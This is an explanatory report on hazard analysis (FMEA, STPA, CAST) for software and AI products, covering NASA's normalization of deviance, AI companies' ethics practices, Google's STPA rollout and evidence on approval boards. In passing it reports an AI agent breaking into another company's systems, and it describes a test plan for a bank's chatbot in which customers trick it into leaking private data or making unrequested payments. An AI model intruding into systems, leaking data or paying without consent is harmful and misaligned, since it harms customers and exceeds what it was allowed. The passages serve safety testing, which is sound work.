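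Schedule pressure influenced which problems got attention. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but never delayed them for "a thorough hazard analysis" of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against flying because of the freezing forecast, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe instead of showing that it was safe.

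After the Challenger accident, NASA redid its FMEA, reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly and let engineers attend all levels of the review. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam, another problem it had watched for years and come to regard as normal. Vaughan argues that NASA changed its procedures more than its distribution of power. The new safety office never got the direct authority the investigators had asked for, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undid some of the improvements.

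This is unusually direct evidence that a better FMEA doesn't help much if the habits around it stay the same, but it comes from a single organisation. Vaughan also worked for the board that investigated Columbia, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent support.

### Drift without a decision

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a similar slide in more general terms. People at work have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits. If they spend too much, the company fails. If they work too hard, they can't keep it up. If they take too many shortcuts, they have an accident. Managers push them away from the first limit, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from the second, so both pressures push them towards the third. This can happen without anyone deciding to be less safe, because people keep trying small changes and tend to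 keep the ones that save money or effort.

People may not notice how close they are to the limit of safe operation, especially where several safeguards protect against the same accident, because dropping one has no visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium after people in different parts of the shipping business had each tried to save money on things like loading, passenger numbers and timetables. None of them could see how all these decisions combined.

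Suppose the shop has three checks against false refund claims, run by three teams. Each check stops 90% of the false claims that reach it, customers make 1,000 such claims a month, and each claim is for £60. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that a claim that fools one check is no more likely to fool the next.)

| Checks still in use | False claims paid each month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | £60 |
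| 2 | 10 | £600 |
| 1 | 100 | £6,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | £60,000 |

When the first team drops its check, it costs the shop an extra £540 a month, which is easy to miss. When the last team drops an equally good check, it costs the shop an extra £54,000 a month. Neither team can work out the cost without knowing what the others have done. They could find this out from a hazard analysis that lists all three checks, provided that somebody reads it before dropping one.

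Rasmussen thinks that safety campaigns push people back from the limit, but only while they last. Wider safety margins may not help either, because people adapt to them and use them up. He would rather make the limit visible and give people practice in working near it. His model comes from studying accidents and doesn't include measurements of how fast organisations drift, so the shop can use it to learn what to look out for but not to estimate how much time it has.

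### "We can always roll it back"

Software companies have their own unwritten rules. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) applied Vaughan's idea to Silicon Valley, where a common motto was "fail fast, fail often". They drew on their own fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it their personal mission. A big difference they noted was that NASA had defined the losses it would not tolerate (life, equipment and the mission), while the technology companies had no such formal boundary.

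The motto makes sense for much of what these companies do. If customers dislike a new button, the team can restore the old one within the hour. But the habit of treating decisions as reversible spreads to decisions that can't be undone. An STPA team that thinks it can undo anything will struggle to name an unacceptable loss. In an FMEA, the habit lowers the severity score. The shop's team rated a refund for a purchase never made at 6 × 5 × 7 = 210, well over its threshold of 125. If somebody argues that severity should fall from 6 to 2 because the team can switch off the refund tool at any time, the result is 70 and the row needs no action, even though switching off the tool won't recover the money.

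Kroll and colleagues offer a counterexample from the same industry. Teams that keep large websites running often have an error budget, an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the company's culture deliberately discourages this, and somebody has to write an account of what happened.

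Software companies can make launches wait by setting the rules before anyone is arguing about a particular launch. The error budget works partly because executives already care about downtime. It wouldn't catch the double refund, which causes no downtime. The shop would need a second budget, perhaps for wrong payments, and someone to count them.

### A passed test counts as proof

Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers treat benchmark results as evidence of safety. A benchmark measures a model, but harm depends on how people use it. In one case they cite, a healthcare model chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients who are equally ill, so the model underestimated their needs, and it would have done so even if its cost predictions were very accurate. The developers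 had worried about bias but didn't see that using cost as the target introduced it.

Good results for one product are also weak evidence that another is safe. Boeing argued to regulators that a system for its 737 MAX airliner was safe enough because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing hadn't explained to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed. If the shop relies on the model supplier's published test scores, it is making a similar argument.

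Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe this habit inside companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former staff on responsible AI work, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and online seminars. When one interviewee recommended tools for checking whether a model treated groups of people equally, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer. Academics had publicly criticised one large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches had their own reviews and metrics and "issues like that rarely surface".

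A team with this habit will probably do the parts of a hazard analysis that produce a number and skimp on the rest. It may test whether the assistant follows refund rules in 98% of conversations but never ask when following them would be wrong. The hourly copy of the payment records creates that kind of danger.

### The people who ship decide

Product managers had the most power in the companies Ali and colleagues studied, because they controlled the time and money for each product. Ethics staff found most colleagues agreeable but couldn't require them to change anything. A former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would support a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

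So they learned to persuade product teams, and one interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help them make a better product instead. This is sensible and gets some problems fixed, but it also filters the findings of an analysis, because a wrongly withheld refund is harder to present as a quality problem than an error that costs the shop money.

The burden of proof also fell on the people urging caution, as it had at NASA. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for evidence that slowing some activity on the platform would cost the company less than leaving it alone. The standard of proof was so high that he never saw anyone meet it.

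Reorganisations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. An STPA depends on this kind of knowledge. A control structure may name a support manager who can switch off the refund tool, but after a reorganisation that manager may have moved to another department, and their replacement may not know about the promise to fix the payment system.

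Kroll and colleagues list a safety review without a veto among the signs of trouble in AI companies. They ask what use a security test is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. They partly concede that a failed test still gives a whistleblower something to show people, though that only helps where whistleblowing works.

### Bad news stays off the page

People sometimes avoid a written record because they fear lawsuits, as interviewees in an earlier section explained. They may also avoid one because they know their bosses don't like bad news. According to Kroll and colleagues, Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News".

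The most useful example is Silicon Valley Bank, where staff ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

An FMEA makes this easy. If the shop's team lowers occurrence from 5 to 4 and detection from 7 to 5 in the same refund row, the score falls from 210 to 6 × 4 × 5 = 120, just under the threshold. Nobody has to lie, because every score is a judgement and a reasonable person could defend the new ones. A manager who sees only the final worksheet will find a complete analysis with no urgent problems.

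Companies also tell each other little about the problems they find. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and don't deal with biases their own researchers find until outsiders expose them. Companies therefore learn mainly from each other's public scandals and end up with the same blind spots. A team brainstorming failure modes for its FMEA is likely to think of failures that have been in the news.

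Some organisations appoint an official critic to counter this. Kroll and colleagues report that, in experiments, a designated devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was only a role. They prefer critics who have independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence on the decision. They also suggest a premortem, in which the whole team assumes the project has already failed and explains why. This gives people permission to mention doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. The shop could run one in an hour.

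### Speaking up is a personal crusade

When nobody has the job of stopping a product, someone needs the courage to do it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. He left because he expected to be the one to spot a serious problem near a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Others said that people from marginalised backgrounds felt the most pressure to speak up, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Google fired her in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams, saying it had moved individual staff into the product teams.

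The same fear made it hard for the researchers to recruit interviewees. They contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people with the worst experiences may have been the least able to talk.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses for *It's about power* and interviewed 21 of the respondents, only one of whom worked for a Big Tech company at the time. All of them had volunteered to talk about an ethical concern, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. But it found that even well-paid engineers often lacked the power to get a problem fixed, and some described anxiety and depression after trying.

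One engineer raised concerns on two projects and got very different responses. He noticed an error in software that simulated construction cranes, at a time when several serious crane accidents had made everyone nervous. The company held a big investigation and traced the error to wrongly entered data. On another project, a client wanted to round down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested a third answer, "check further", for properties on the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He was equally willing to speak up both times, and both faults had a technical fix, but in the crane case the people around him already feared the harm.

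Refusal sometimes works without that advantage. An engineer on a hospital system thought that a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. But a company can't rely on such people for safety, because if only one stubborn engineer raises hazards, the analysis ends when that engineer changes jobs. SafeScrum's daily safety question, which everyone has to answer, is better in this respect because it makes raising hazards routine.

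More recent evidence suggests that ordinary developers are still uncomfortable. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers, carried out in 2024 for researchers in Oslo. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. At the leading AI companies, employees who speak up are now less alone. More than a thousand employees signed the 2026 letter on slowing AI development, and OpenAI stopped a rollout that September over its own researchers' concerns. The studies from 2019 and 2023 probably now describe ordinary software companies better than the leading AI companies.

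### How far does the comparison with NASA go?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They match each of four mechanisms from disaster research to AI development.

| Mechanism | In a past disaster | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger's launch had already slipped several times | Competition makes safety tests look like delays |
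| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | A release without an incident counts in favour of the next, more capable model |
| Structural secrecy | At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff worked around small faults without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakened oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the regulator | Companies write, apply and enforce their own release rules |

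They offer no measurements from inside any AI company. Their evidence is published policies, safety researchers' public resignations and earlier writing on AI, and they admit that all of it would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that this knowledge is enough.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. If 90% of all organisations under commercial pressure had these habits, investigators would find the habits before about 90% of disasters, even if they had no effect. Detailed histories like Vaughan's show how the habits contributed to one accident, but, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show how many organisations drift for decades without one. Barkett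 and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pattern in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, but researchers who look for a pattern are more likely to publish when they find it.

Kroll and colleagues draw on the same disasters, but they reject speculation about catastrophes from future AI and want attention on the harms that existing products do to people now. Barkett and colleagues worry mainly about the companies building the most powerful models. Because the analogy with these disasters supports both positions, it can't do much to settle their disagreement. The two papers and the field studies are also less independent than they seem, because Andrew Smart of Google Research co-authored *Unsafe at any AUC*, Ali and colleagues' study, and Rismani and colleagues' interview study on hazard analysis.

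Unlike NASA, a software team can try a release on a few users first and withdraw a bad one, often within hours. Rasmussen's account allows for this, because he expects an accident when people cross the limit irreversibly. A team that can reverse the crossing gets a warning that Challenger's engineers never had. But withdrawing the software doesn't always undo the harm. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, switching it off doesn't undo the break-in. So the comparison with a launch is weak for a badly worded greeting but fairly strong for an assistant that can send money or act on other people's computers.

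NASA also had a written standard, and its waivers left a record of departures that Vaughan could study. Most AI product teams have never written down what they would refuse to accept, so nobody can tell when their standards slip. Even a short hazard analysis would give these teams a useful baseline.

Barkett and colleagues propose telling learning from drift by checking what happened just before a company revised its safety rules. Changes that follow new safety information suggest learning, and looser rules that follow a rival's move suggest drift. Nobody has done this systematically yet. The few revisions described earlier show signs of both, since OpenAI added a clause about rivals in 2025 and tightened its controls after the break-in in 2026. The shop could run the same check on its FMEA worksheet by recording the date and reason for every changed score. If the occurrence score for false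 refunds drops after three months of payment data, the team has learned something, but a drop four days before a launch would need an explanation.

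## What happened when Google brought STPA to its software teams?

Google adopted STPA voluntarily, and its teams kept releasing software quickly while they learned it. The method was introduced by site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running and get called to repair them when they break. This responsibility gives them a motive for hazard analysis that most of the product teams in the earlier interviews lacked.

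Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein and colleagues. Two engineers worked part-time on a pilot for five months. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, described the pilot in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes their main finding, that doing the analysis beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

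If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five person-months, or 800 hours, which is 200 hours per incident. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how serious the incidents were, since cutting off millions of users does far more harm than slowing down an internal tool. The claim also concerns incidents that had already happened, and it is easier to find a fault when you know the damage it did.

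*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, explains why Google wanted a new method. Error budgets, the agreed amounts of downtime described in the previous section, work for a web page that can fail now and then, but not for privacy breaches or lost data, where the acceptable amount is zero. Google's engineers were also used to learning from past failures, but they work to prevent the failures they would learn from. Their diagrams of how data moves between programs could have more than 100 boxes, with no indication of where to start looking.

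### The missing road closure

Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from outside suppliers. Google's engineers designed a program that would keep a supplier's last file, compare it with the new one, and send the map instructions to add or remove closures. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer on Google Maps, says in Google's 2025 podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that everyone who looked at the design approved it.

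The flaw appears when an instruction fails to get through. Klein and colleagues use three roads to show what happens.

| File | Closures listed by the supplier | Instruction sent to the map | Closures on the map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | None needed | I-95, 14th Street |
| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street (fails) | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

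Klein's example is a parade in New York that the city planned months ahead. Google has the closure on file, but the app still sends drivers across the route. 25th Street is in both the second and the third file, so the program finds no difference and never tries to add it again. The design relied on the last file always matching the live map.

The engineers found the flaw by working down from the hazard that Google Maps doesn't match the supplier's road closures. They drew a control structure and identified an unsafe control action, in which the program doesn't send "create road closure" when a closure in the file is missing from the map. Then they looked for ways this could happen. The program's only information about the map was the previous file, and the diagram showed no feedback from the map. The new design adds that feedback, so the program can check which closures are on the map. The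 shop's refund assistant had much the same problem, because it relied on an hourly copy of the payment records instead of the records themselves.

Klein and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that no component failed in this case, because the request to add 25th Street did fail. An FMEA team could have written "request fails" on its worksheet, but it might well have listed the effect as "closure appears one update late", since people naturally assume that the next file will correct the map. The STPA question was more useful because the engineers had to check that assumption to answer it.

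Klein had asked the developers for an hour and a half, and they found three gaps in the design in that time. They then asked for more. In the end five engineers spent about 27 hours between them, found seven design flaws and covered roughly 20% of the control structure. The 27 hours include the repairs, which only meant rewriting the design document because nobody had built the system yet. (Later presentations give 26 hours.)

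If all five engineers attended the first session, it took 7.5 engineer-hours, and they found a flaw for every 2.5 of them. They found four more in the remaining 19.5 engineer-hours, or about one for every five. Some of that later time was spent on repairs, so the search itself may not have slowed down that much.

The benefits of the analysis are much less certain than the time it took. Klein and colleagues' chart compares the 26 hours with "months" of work to fix the same flaws later, but they call it a coarse characterisation and base it on course material and a 2018 study from the Software Engineering Institute, not on measurements of this project. Thomas and colleagues also say that the analysis prevented a major outage for all users in a region. The flaw in the table would leave only individual roads open on the map, unless many requests failed at once, so this claim presumably depends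 on a worse case or on one of the six flaws that the engineers describe in less detail.

### Warnings that nobody received

A 2021 outage is Google's main example of missing feedback. Google limits how much computing each internal service may use, and a program called the quota rightsizer lowers the limit when a service keeps using less than its share. That year, the rightsizer got a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new limit well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that somebody could stop it, but nobody was notified. When the time ran out, the limit fell and a significant outage followed.

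In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same outage and gives the delay as 30 days. Holthaus notes that there were signs of the coming change but no engineer was monitoring them. Any message to the right person during the delay could have prevented the outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that engineers had paid much more attention to the formula for setting limits than to the usage figure that went into it. They often find this pattern as they analyse more systems.

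The quota case is more an illustration of the method than a test of it, because anyone who knows how an outage ended can draw the missing arrow. Thomas and colleagues come closer to a test when they report that STPA several times identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws led to a major outage, though they don't name the outages. If the claim is right, it is stronger evidence than the road-closure case, where readers have to imagine what would have happened.

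It also means that Google knew about the flaws and had the outages anyway. A few weeks may not be long enough for another team to get to a repair in its backlog. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google makes quick temporary fixes and puts the larger repairs through its normal planning. This limits disruption, but a hazard can remain until the planned work is done.

Google also uses CAST, a related method to STPA for investigating accidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) compares CAST with the company's usual root-cause analysis. Google Maps had imported a US census dataset with city names for all 50 states, and the names were wrong in six of them. People on Reddit asked why the word "balance" had appeared next to some places.

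The ordinary review found two root causes: the tools for checking the data were inadequate, and the engineers had checked a poor sample of states. A random sample of five states would have missed all six faulty ones about half the time. The CAST analysis examined what each group had believed. The programme managers had assumed the data had the same form in every state, and didn't know that the default checks were wrong for this kind of data. During the repair, their manual corrections conflicted with the engineers' attempt to restore the old data, partly because responsibility was spread across teams that had changed over time.

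Barroso considers CAST's lessons far better than those of the ordinary review, but the two improvement plans differ less. The ordinary review had already listed the conflicting repairs among the things that went wrong, but its plan covered only tools and checking. The CAST plan added incident response, which is a real gain, although a second analysis of an incident starts with the results of the first.

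### Teaching the method

Training began in 2021 with a class of 40 people. The teachers used the standard examples from other industries, including the Mars Polar Lander. Holthaus recalls that people typically found the examples interesting but couldn't see what they had to do with a system made only of software.

So the teachers switched to software examples and started with the control structure alone. The first two-day workshop still went badly. Seven people brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors couldn't learn each one quickly enough to give useful advice. Participants struggled to decide how much detail to include. They also found the control structure less interesting without the later steps, which use it to find flaws.

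Google then offered one-hour courses on each step of STPA, which introduced the step with an example from outside Google and then applied it to a real Google system. People liked these, so the teachers built a three-day workshop on the same principle. It filled up within a few days of being announced, but only about half of the people who registered came. Holthaus thinks they probably couldn't set aside three days for training.

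Most of those who did come enjoyed the workshop and then never ran STPA on their own system. This is the most informative result in Google's account, because these people had volunteered, liked the method and worked for a company that wanted them to use it. The university teacher in the earlier interviews saw the same thing when teaching students fault trees.

Google has responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials that show a strong result from a Google system and then advertise the workshop, so that the people who sign up are those most likely to attend. When Holthaus wrote, Google was still building a self-serve version, made up of short recordings with homework. After each recording, engineers fill in templates for their own system. By the end they should have a first draft of the analysis, which an STPA expert then helps them finish.

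Holthaus hopes that working in small steps will be less intimidating, but reports no results yet. Thomas tells newcomers that short tutorials aren't training and that they need practice with a qualified instructor. Google's plan partly follows this advice, since it uses the tutorials mainly for recruitment and keeps an expert involved, but this means the number of experts limits the number of analyses. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) mention in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has analysed dozens of critical systems in five years, which would be about seven a year if the total were three dozen. The self-serve version is meant to reduce the time an expert spends on each analysis and to produce more experts.

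The teachers also learned which arguments persuade software engineers. One is that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred by locating the decisions that could go wrong. Another is that gaps in information show up as missing arrows on the control structure diagram. A typical diagram for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. In one real case with only four, the team immediately noticed that one controller had no information about something it had to decide. Klein, who calls himself a former "STPA hater", now promotes the method. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer who appears with Klein on the podcast, says the most common finding is broken feedback, followed by nobody being able to say what the system is for.

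### A fifth of the analysis

Klein says Google's engineers usually do only about 20% of an STPA, because by then they have found so much that they have no time for the rest. Snover says MIT's specialists are "sort of absolutists" because they developed the method for things like nuclear plants, where engineers have to deal with every scenario. Snover thinks commercial software needs a lighter version.

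The figures support stopping early. If the rest of the road-closure system had taken as long per box, a full analysis would have needed about 135 hours. If the engineers started with the parts that worried them most, they would also have found fewer serious flaws in the later parts.

But a partial analysis gives up STPA's main advantage over brainstorming. Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". A team that has covered a fifth of the diagram doesn't have that list, because it has seven good findings but doesn't know what it would find in the rest. That may be acceptable for road closures, but it would be a poor basis for a safety case.

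Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, tried an even looser version of STPA on a project to choose generative-AI training material for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the project's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours in all. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "not exhaustive". The analysis led to suggestions for stronger support from leaders, better status reports, a faster launch and a better assessment of the training's impact, some of which a manager might have proposed without STPA. The project had nothing to do with safety, so it mainly shows that busy people can get something from the method in little time.

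Google's other departure is in how it chooses which problems to fix first. An FMEA team would score how often each problem is likely to happen. Klein argues that such estimates are unreliable without many past cases, so the Maps engineers consider how many ways a scenario can come about and, above all, how much it costs to prevent. They look for the fixes that remove 80% of the problems for 20% of the cost.

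Counting the ways something can go wrong is a rough substitute for probability, and it can mislead, because ten ways that each occur once in a century matter less than one that occurs every week. Ranking fixes by effort has a different weakness. At the shop, it would favour holding every refund for an hour, which takes one team an afternoon, over the payment-system rule, which takes another team six weeks. That is a good place to start, but if the shop finds a few new easy fixes every quarter, it may never get round to the rule. The grid of effort against impact that Klein and colleagues use helps a little, because it puts high-effort but valuable repairs in a corner marked "Big projects", though somebody still has to schedule them.

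### How good is the evidence?

Almost everything known about Google's experience with STPA comes from people who promote it. The engineers who wrote the articles and gave the talks also run the analyses or teach the courses, and Thomas helped develop the method. Some of the publicity is overenthusiastic. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, for example, Klein (2025) tells the audience that STPA can help them become "a 1000x engineer".

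Klein's talk of March 2025 and the podcast that July both use the same road-closure project as their main example. The October workshop ends with it, and the March 2026 presentation cites it as proof that the method works, so the four accounts are evidence of only one success. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks per analysis, but they don't list the scenarios, and Google's engineers don't describe an analysis that found nothing. The engineers deserve some credit for reporting the half-empty workshop and the participants who never used the method, which people only selling a product would have left out.

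The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with further ordinary review. STPA found seven flaws in the road-closure design after reviewers had approved it, but the developers also spent more time on the design, with someone prompting them. Another 27 hours of ordinary review might have found some of the same flaws. Steve McGhee, the podcast's host, brought up the similarity to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, which already works by comparing the intended state with the actual one. A reviewer who knew that pattern well could have asked why the new program didn't do the same.

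Google could test this with a small trial. For the next 20 designs, it could give half the reviewers an STPA facilitator and the other half the same number of hours for a second ordinary review, then count the serious flaws each group finds. Counting outages instead would take much longer. If Google compared 20 systems that had an analysis with 20 that didn't, and each system normally had a major outage every four years, each group would normally have about five a year. Even if STPA halved that number, the first year might bring two or three outages in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be luck.

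Google has continued to have big outages. In June 2025 a fault in Google Cloud disrupted Spotify, Discord and many other customers, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the company blamed a new feature it hadn't tested properly. The outage is weak evidence about STPA, since it is unclear whether anyone had analysed that system, but it shows that the method, in use since 2020, either hadn't been applied to every important system or hadn't protected them all.

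In one small test outside Google, the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to an outage at Amazon's cloud service, using limited public information. The blogger concluded that even an amateur could have found the problems in advance, but did the analysis after the outage and so already knew to look at the system for managing internet addresses.

It is also hard to tell how far STPA has spread inside Google. In 2024, Google engineers called STAMP, the theory behind STPA, "the future of SRE" (site reliability engineering), while Google's reliability page describes the company as "exploring" it. The second edition of Google's SRE book will have a chapter on STPA and CAST, according to Thomas and colleagues. Nobody reports how many teams use either method without an expert's help.

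### From outages to AI products

Most of these cases involve ordinary software that moves data. A closure is either on the map or not, so the engineers could define the hazard in a sentence and check for it. An AI product has many parts like that, and the shop's double refund is this kind of fault. But nobody has a file of correct answers for checking whether a chatbot flatters its users. An STPA team could list "the assistant encourages a harmful plan" as a hazard, but people would have to agree on which replies count.

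Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) comes closer to AI products. In this presentation, Google Cloud engineer Yury Niño applies STPA to a bank's conversational agent. Niño then uses the unsafe control actions that STPA identifies to decide what to disrupt in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately disrupting a system to see how it copes. According to Niño, Google Maps, Google Cloud and the self-driving car company Waymo all use STPA.

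The analysis identified three hazards: a customer tricks the agent into revealing private information, the agent makes a payment nobody asked for, and a slow connection makes the agent's records differ from the bank's. Each led to an experiment. To test the slow connection, the engineers add five seconds to every call to the bank's systems while many customers use the agent at once. In the payment test, a customer says something like "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop." The agent passes if it treats this as a remark about the future and fails if $2,000 leaves the account.

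Niño draws the modest conclusion that engineers can represent an AI system as a control structure, and the presentation doesn't include the agent's results from the experiments. Some of the hazards mention filters and prompts, although Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components that early. Most people who test AI agents for security would have thought of the first two hazards anyway.

The laptop experiment raises a difficulty that Google's engineers didn't have with road closures. Under the old design, the closure went missing every time the request failed, so one test could prove the fault. A language model may give a different answer each time. If the agent wrongly buys the laptop in 1% of conversations, a tester who tries the sentence once has a 99% chance of missing the error, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of catching it. The bank could avoid most of that testing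 by having its payment software refuse any purchase until the customer presses a button to confirm it.

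## When is a team right to resist formal analysis?

Some teams skip hazard analysis for better reasons than haste, and those reasons are sound for much of an AI product team's work. Some can show a change to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it, which teaches them things that nobody in a meeting would have predicted. Others have worked under approval boards and safety paperwork that took weeks and caught nothing.

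### Learning by gradual release

A hazard analysis is a prediction, and people are bad at predicting what complicated software will do. The hospital teams in the antibiotic study left missed doses off their FMEA, although missed doses were the most common incident on record. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey by the software delivery research programme that Google now owns, warns that outages in live systems often come from interactions between parts that each seem to be working within normal limits. Testing before release can also miss these interactions, because a test environment may never produce the combinations that real customers eventually will.

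Suppose the refund shop has 2,000 chats a day and one customer in ten leaves before asking anything. The team writes a new greeting, which doubles that share without anyone expecting it. If a tenth of customers see the greeting, the team expects 20 of 200 to leave on the first day and sees about 40. It restores the old greeting that evening, having put off some 20 people. A hazard analysis would have cost more than the harm, and probably wouldn't have predicted it. (The shop's numbers are again invented.)

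Now suppose the same release also makes the assistant reveal another customer's address in one chat out of 10,000. The trial covers 1,400 chats in a week, so there is an 87% chance that it never happens during the trial. The team sees no problem and releases the change to everyone. The assistant then reveals an address every five days on average, and rolling back the release can't undo those disclosures.

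Gradual release also works badly when harm appears late. A customer wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere next Christmas, long after the trial has ended.

Relying on user feedback works worst when the people harmed send none. The image-generator trial by Rismani and colleagues contains an unintended example. Its FMEA worksheet lists a failure mode in which a text filter lets through new inappropriate words, and the existing check is for the product team to watch user feedback for complaints. But someone who typed those words on purpose got the picture they wanted and has little reason to complain. If the picture is a sexual image of a real person, the victim may not be a user, and then user feedback is unlikely to reveal the harm.

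Teams that use more AI release more software, but more of their releases go wrong, according to DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which had nearly 5,000 respondents. Supporters of fast release sometimes reply that speed makes up for mistakes because fast teams can also repair quickly. DORA tested a version of this claim by checking whether AI use reduced the harm that unstable releases do to products and their effect on staff burnout, and found no evidence that it did. Quick repair is also less common than the argument assumes, since about 44% of respondents said they typically need a day or more to recover from a bad release.

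### Do approval boards make software more stable?

People who dislike formal analysis often picture a form, a two-week wait and a meeting where senior staff approve a change they don't understand. Many large companies have such a meeting, called a change advisory board. The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA's 2019 survey.

Almost 1,000 people took part, recruited through mailing lists, social media and colleagues. DORA sorted their teams into four groups using two measures of speed and two of stability. The best and worst groups differed widely on these measures.

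| Measure | Elite group (20% of teams) | Low group (12% of teams) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases | Several times a day | Once a month to once every six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Share of changes that degrade the service | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Time to restore the service | Less than an hour | A week to a month |

Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. Its data did support one way approval could do harm. Approvals slow releases, so teams save up changes and release them in bigger batches, which do more damage when they fail. If the shop releases ten changes at once and refunds stop working, the engineers have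 ten possible causes to check instead of one.

*Accelerate* (2018), a book by DORA's founders, reports that outside approval slowed delivery and had no correlation with the share of failed changes. The book, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Research in Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority looked at about a million changes at financial firms. According to sysdesign-wiki, a website of notes on system design, the boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected nothing in 2019. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had a higher success rate.

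A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since engineers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will review their work. The 2.6 figure also has limits. If half the respondents had heavy approval, about 17% of that half would be in the low group, compared with 7% of the others, so most teams with a board would still not be low performers. Half the measures are also about speed, so a team that deliberately releases every two months scores lower for that alone.

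The bigger problem is that a one-time survey can't show whether approval boards cause failures or are a response to them. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have boards because their software kept failing.

Even if DORA is right about boards, the finding applies only partly to hazard analysis. A hazard analysis brings together people who know the system to examine the whole of it, ideally before they build anything, whereas a board of outsiders judges finished changes one at a time. DORA's measure also misses some of the failures that hazard analysis is meant to find. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. The service still works normally when the shop pays a refund twice, so a team with hundreds of double refunds could still belong to DORA's elite group.

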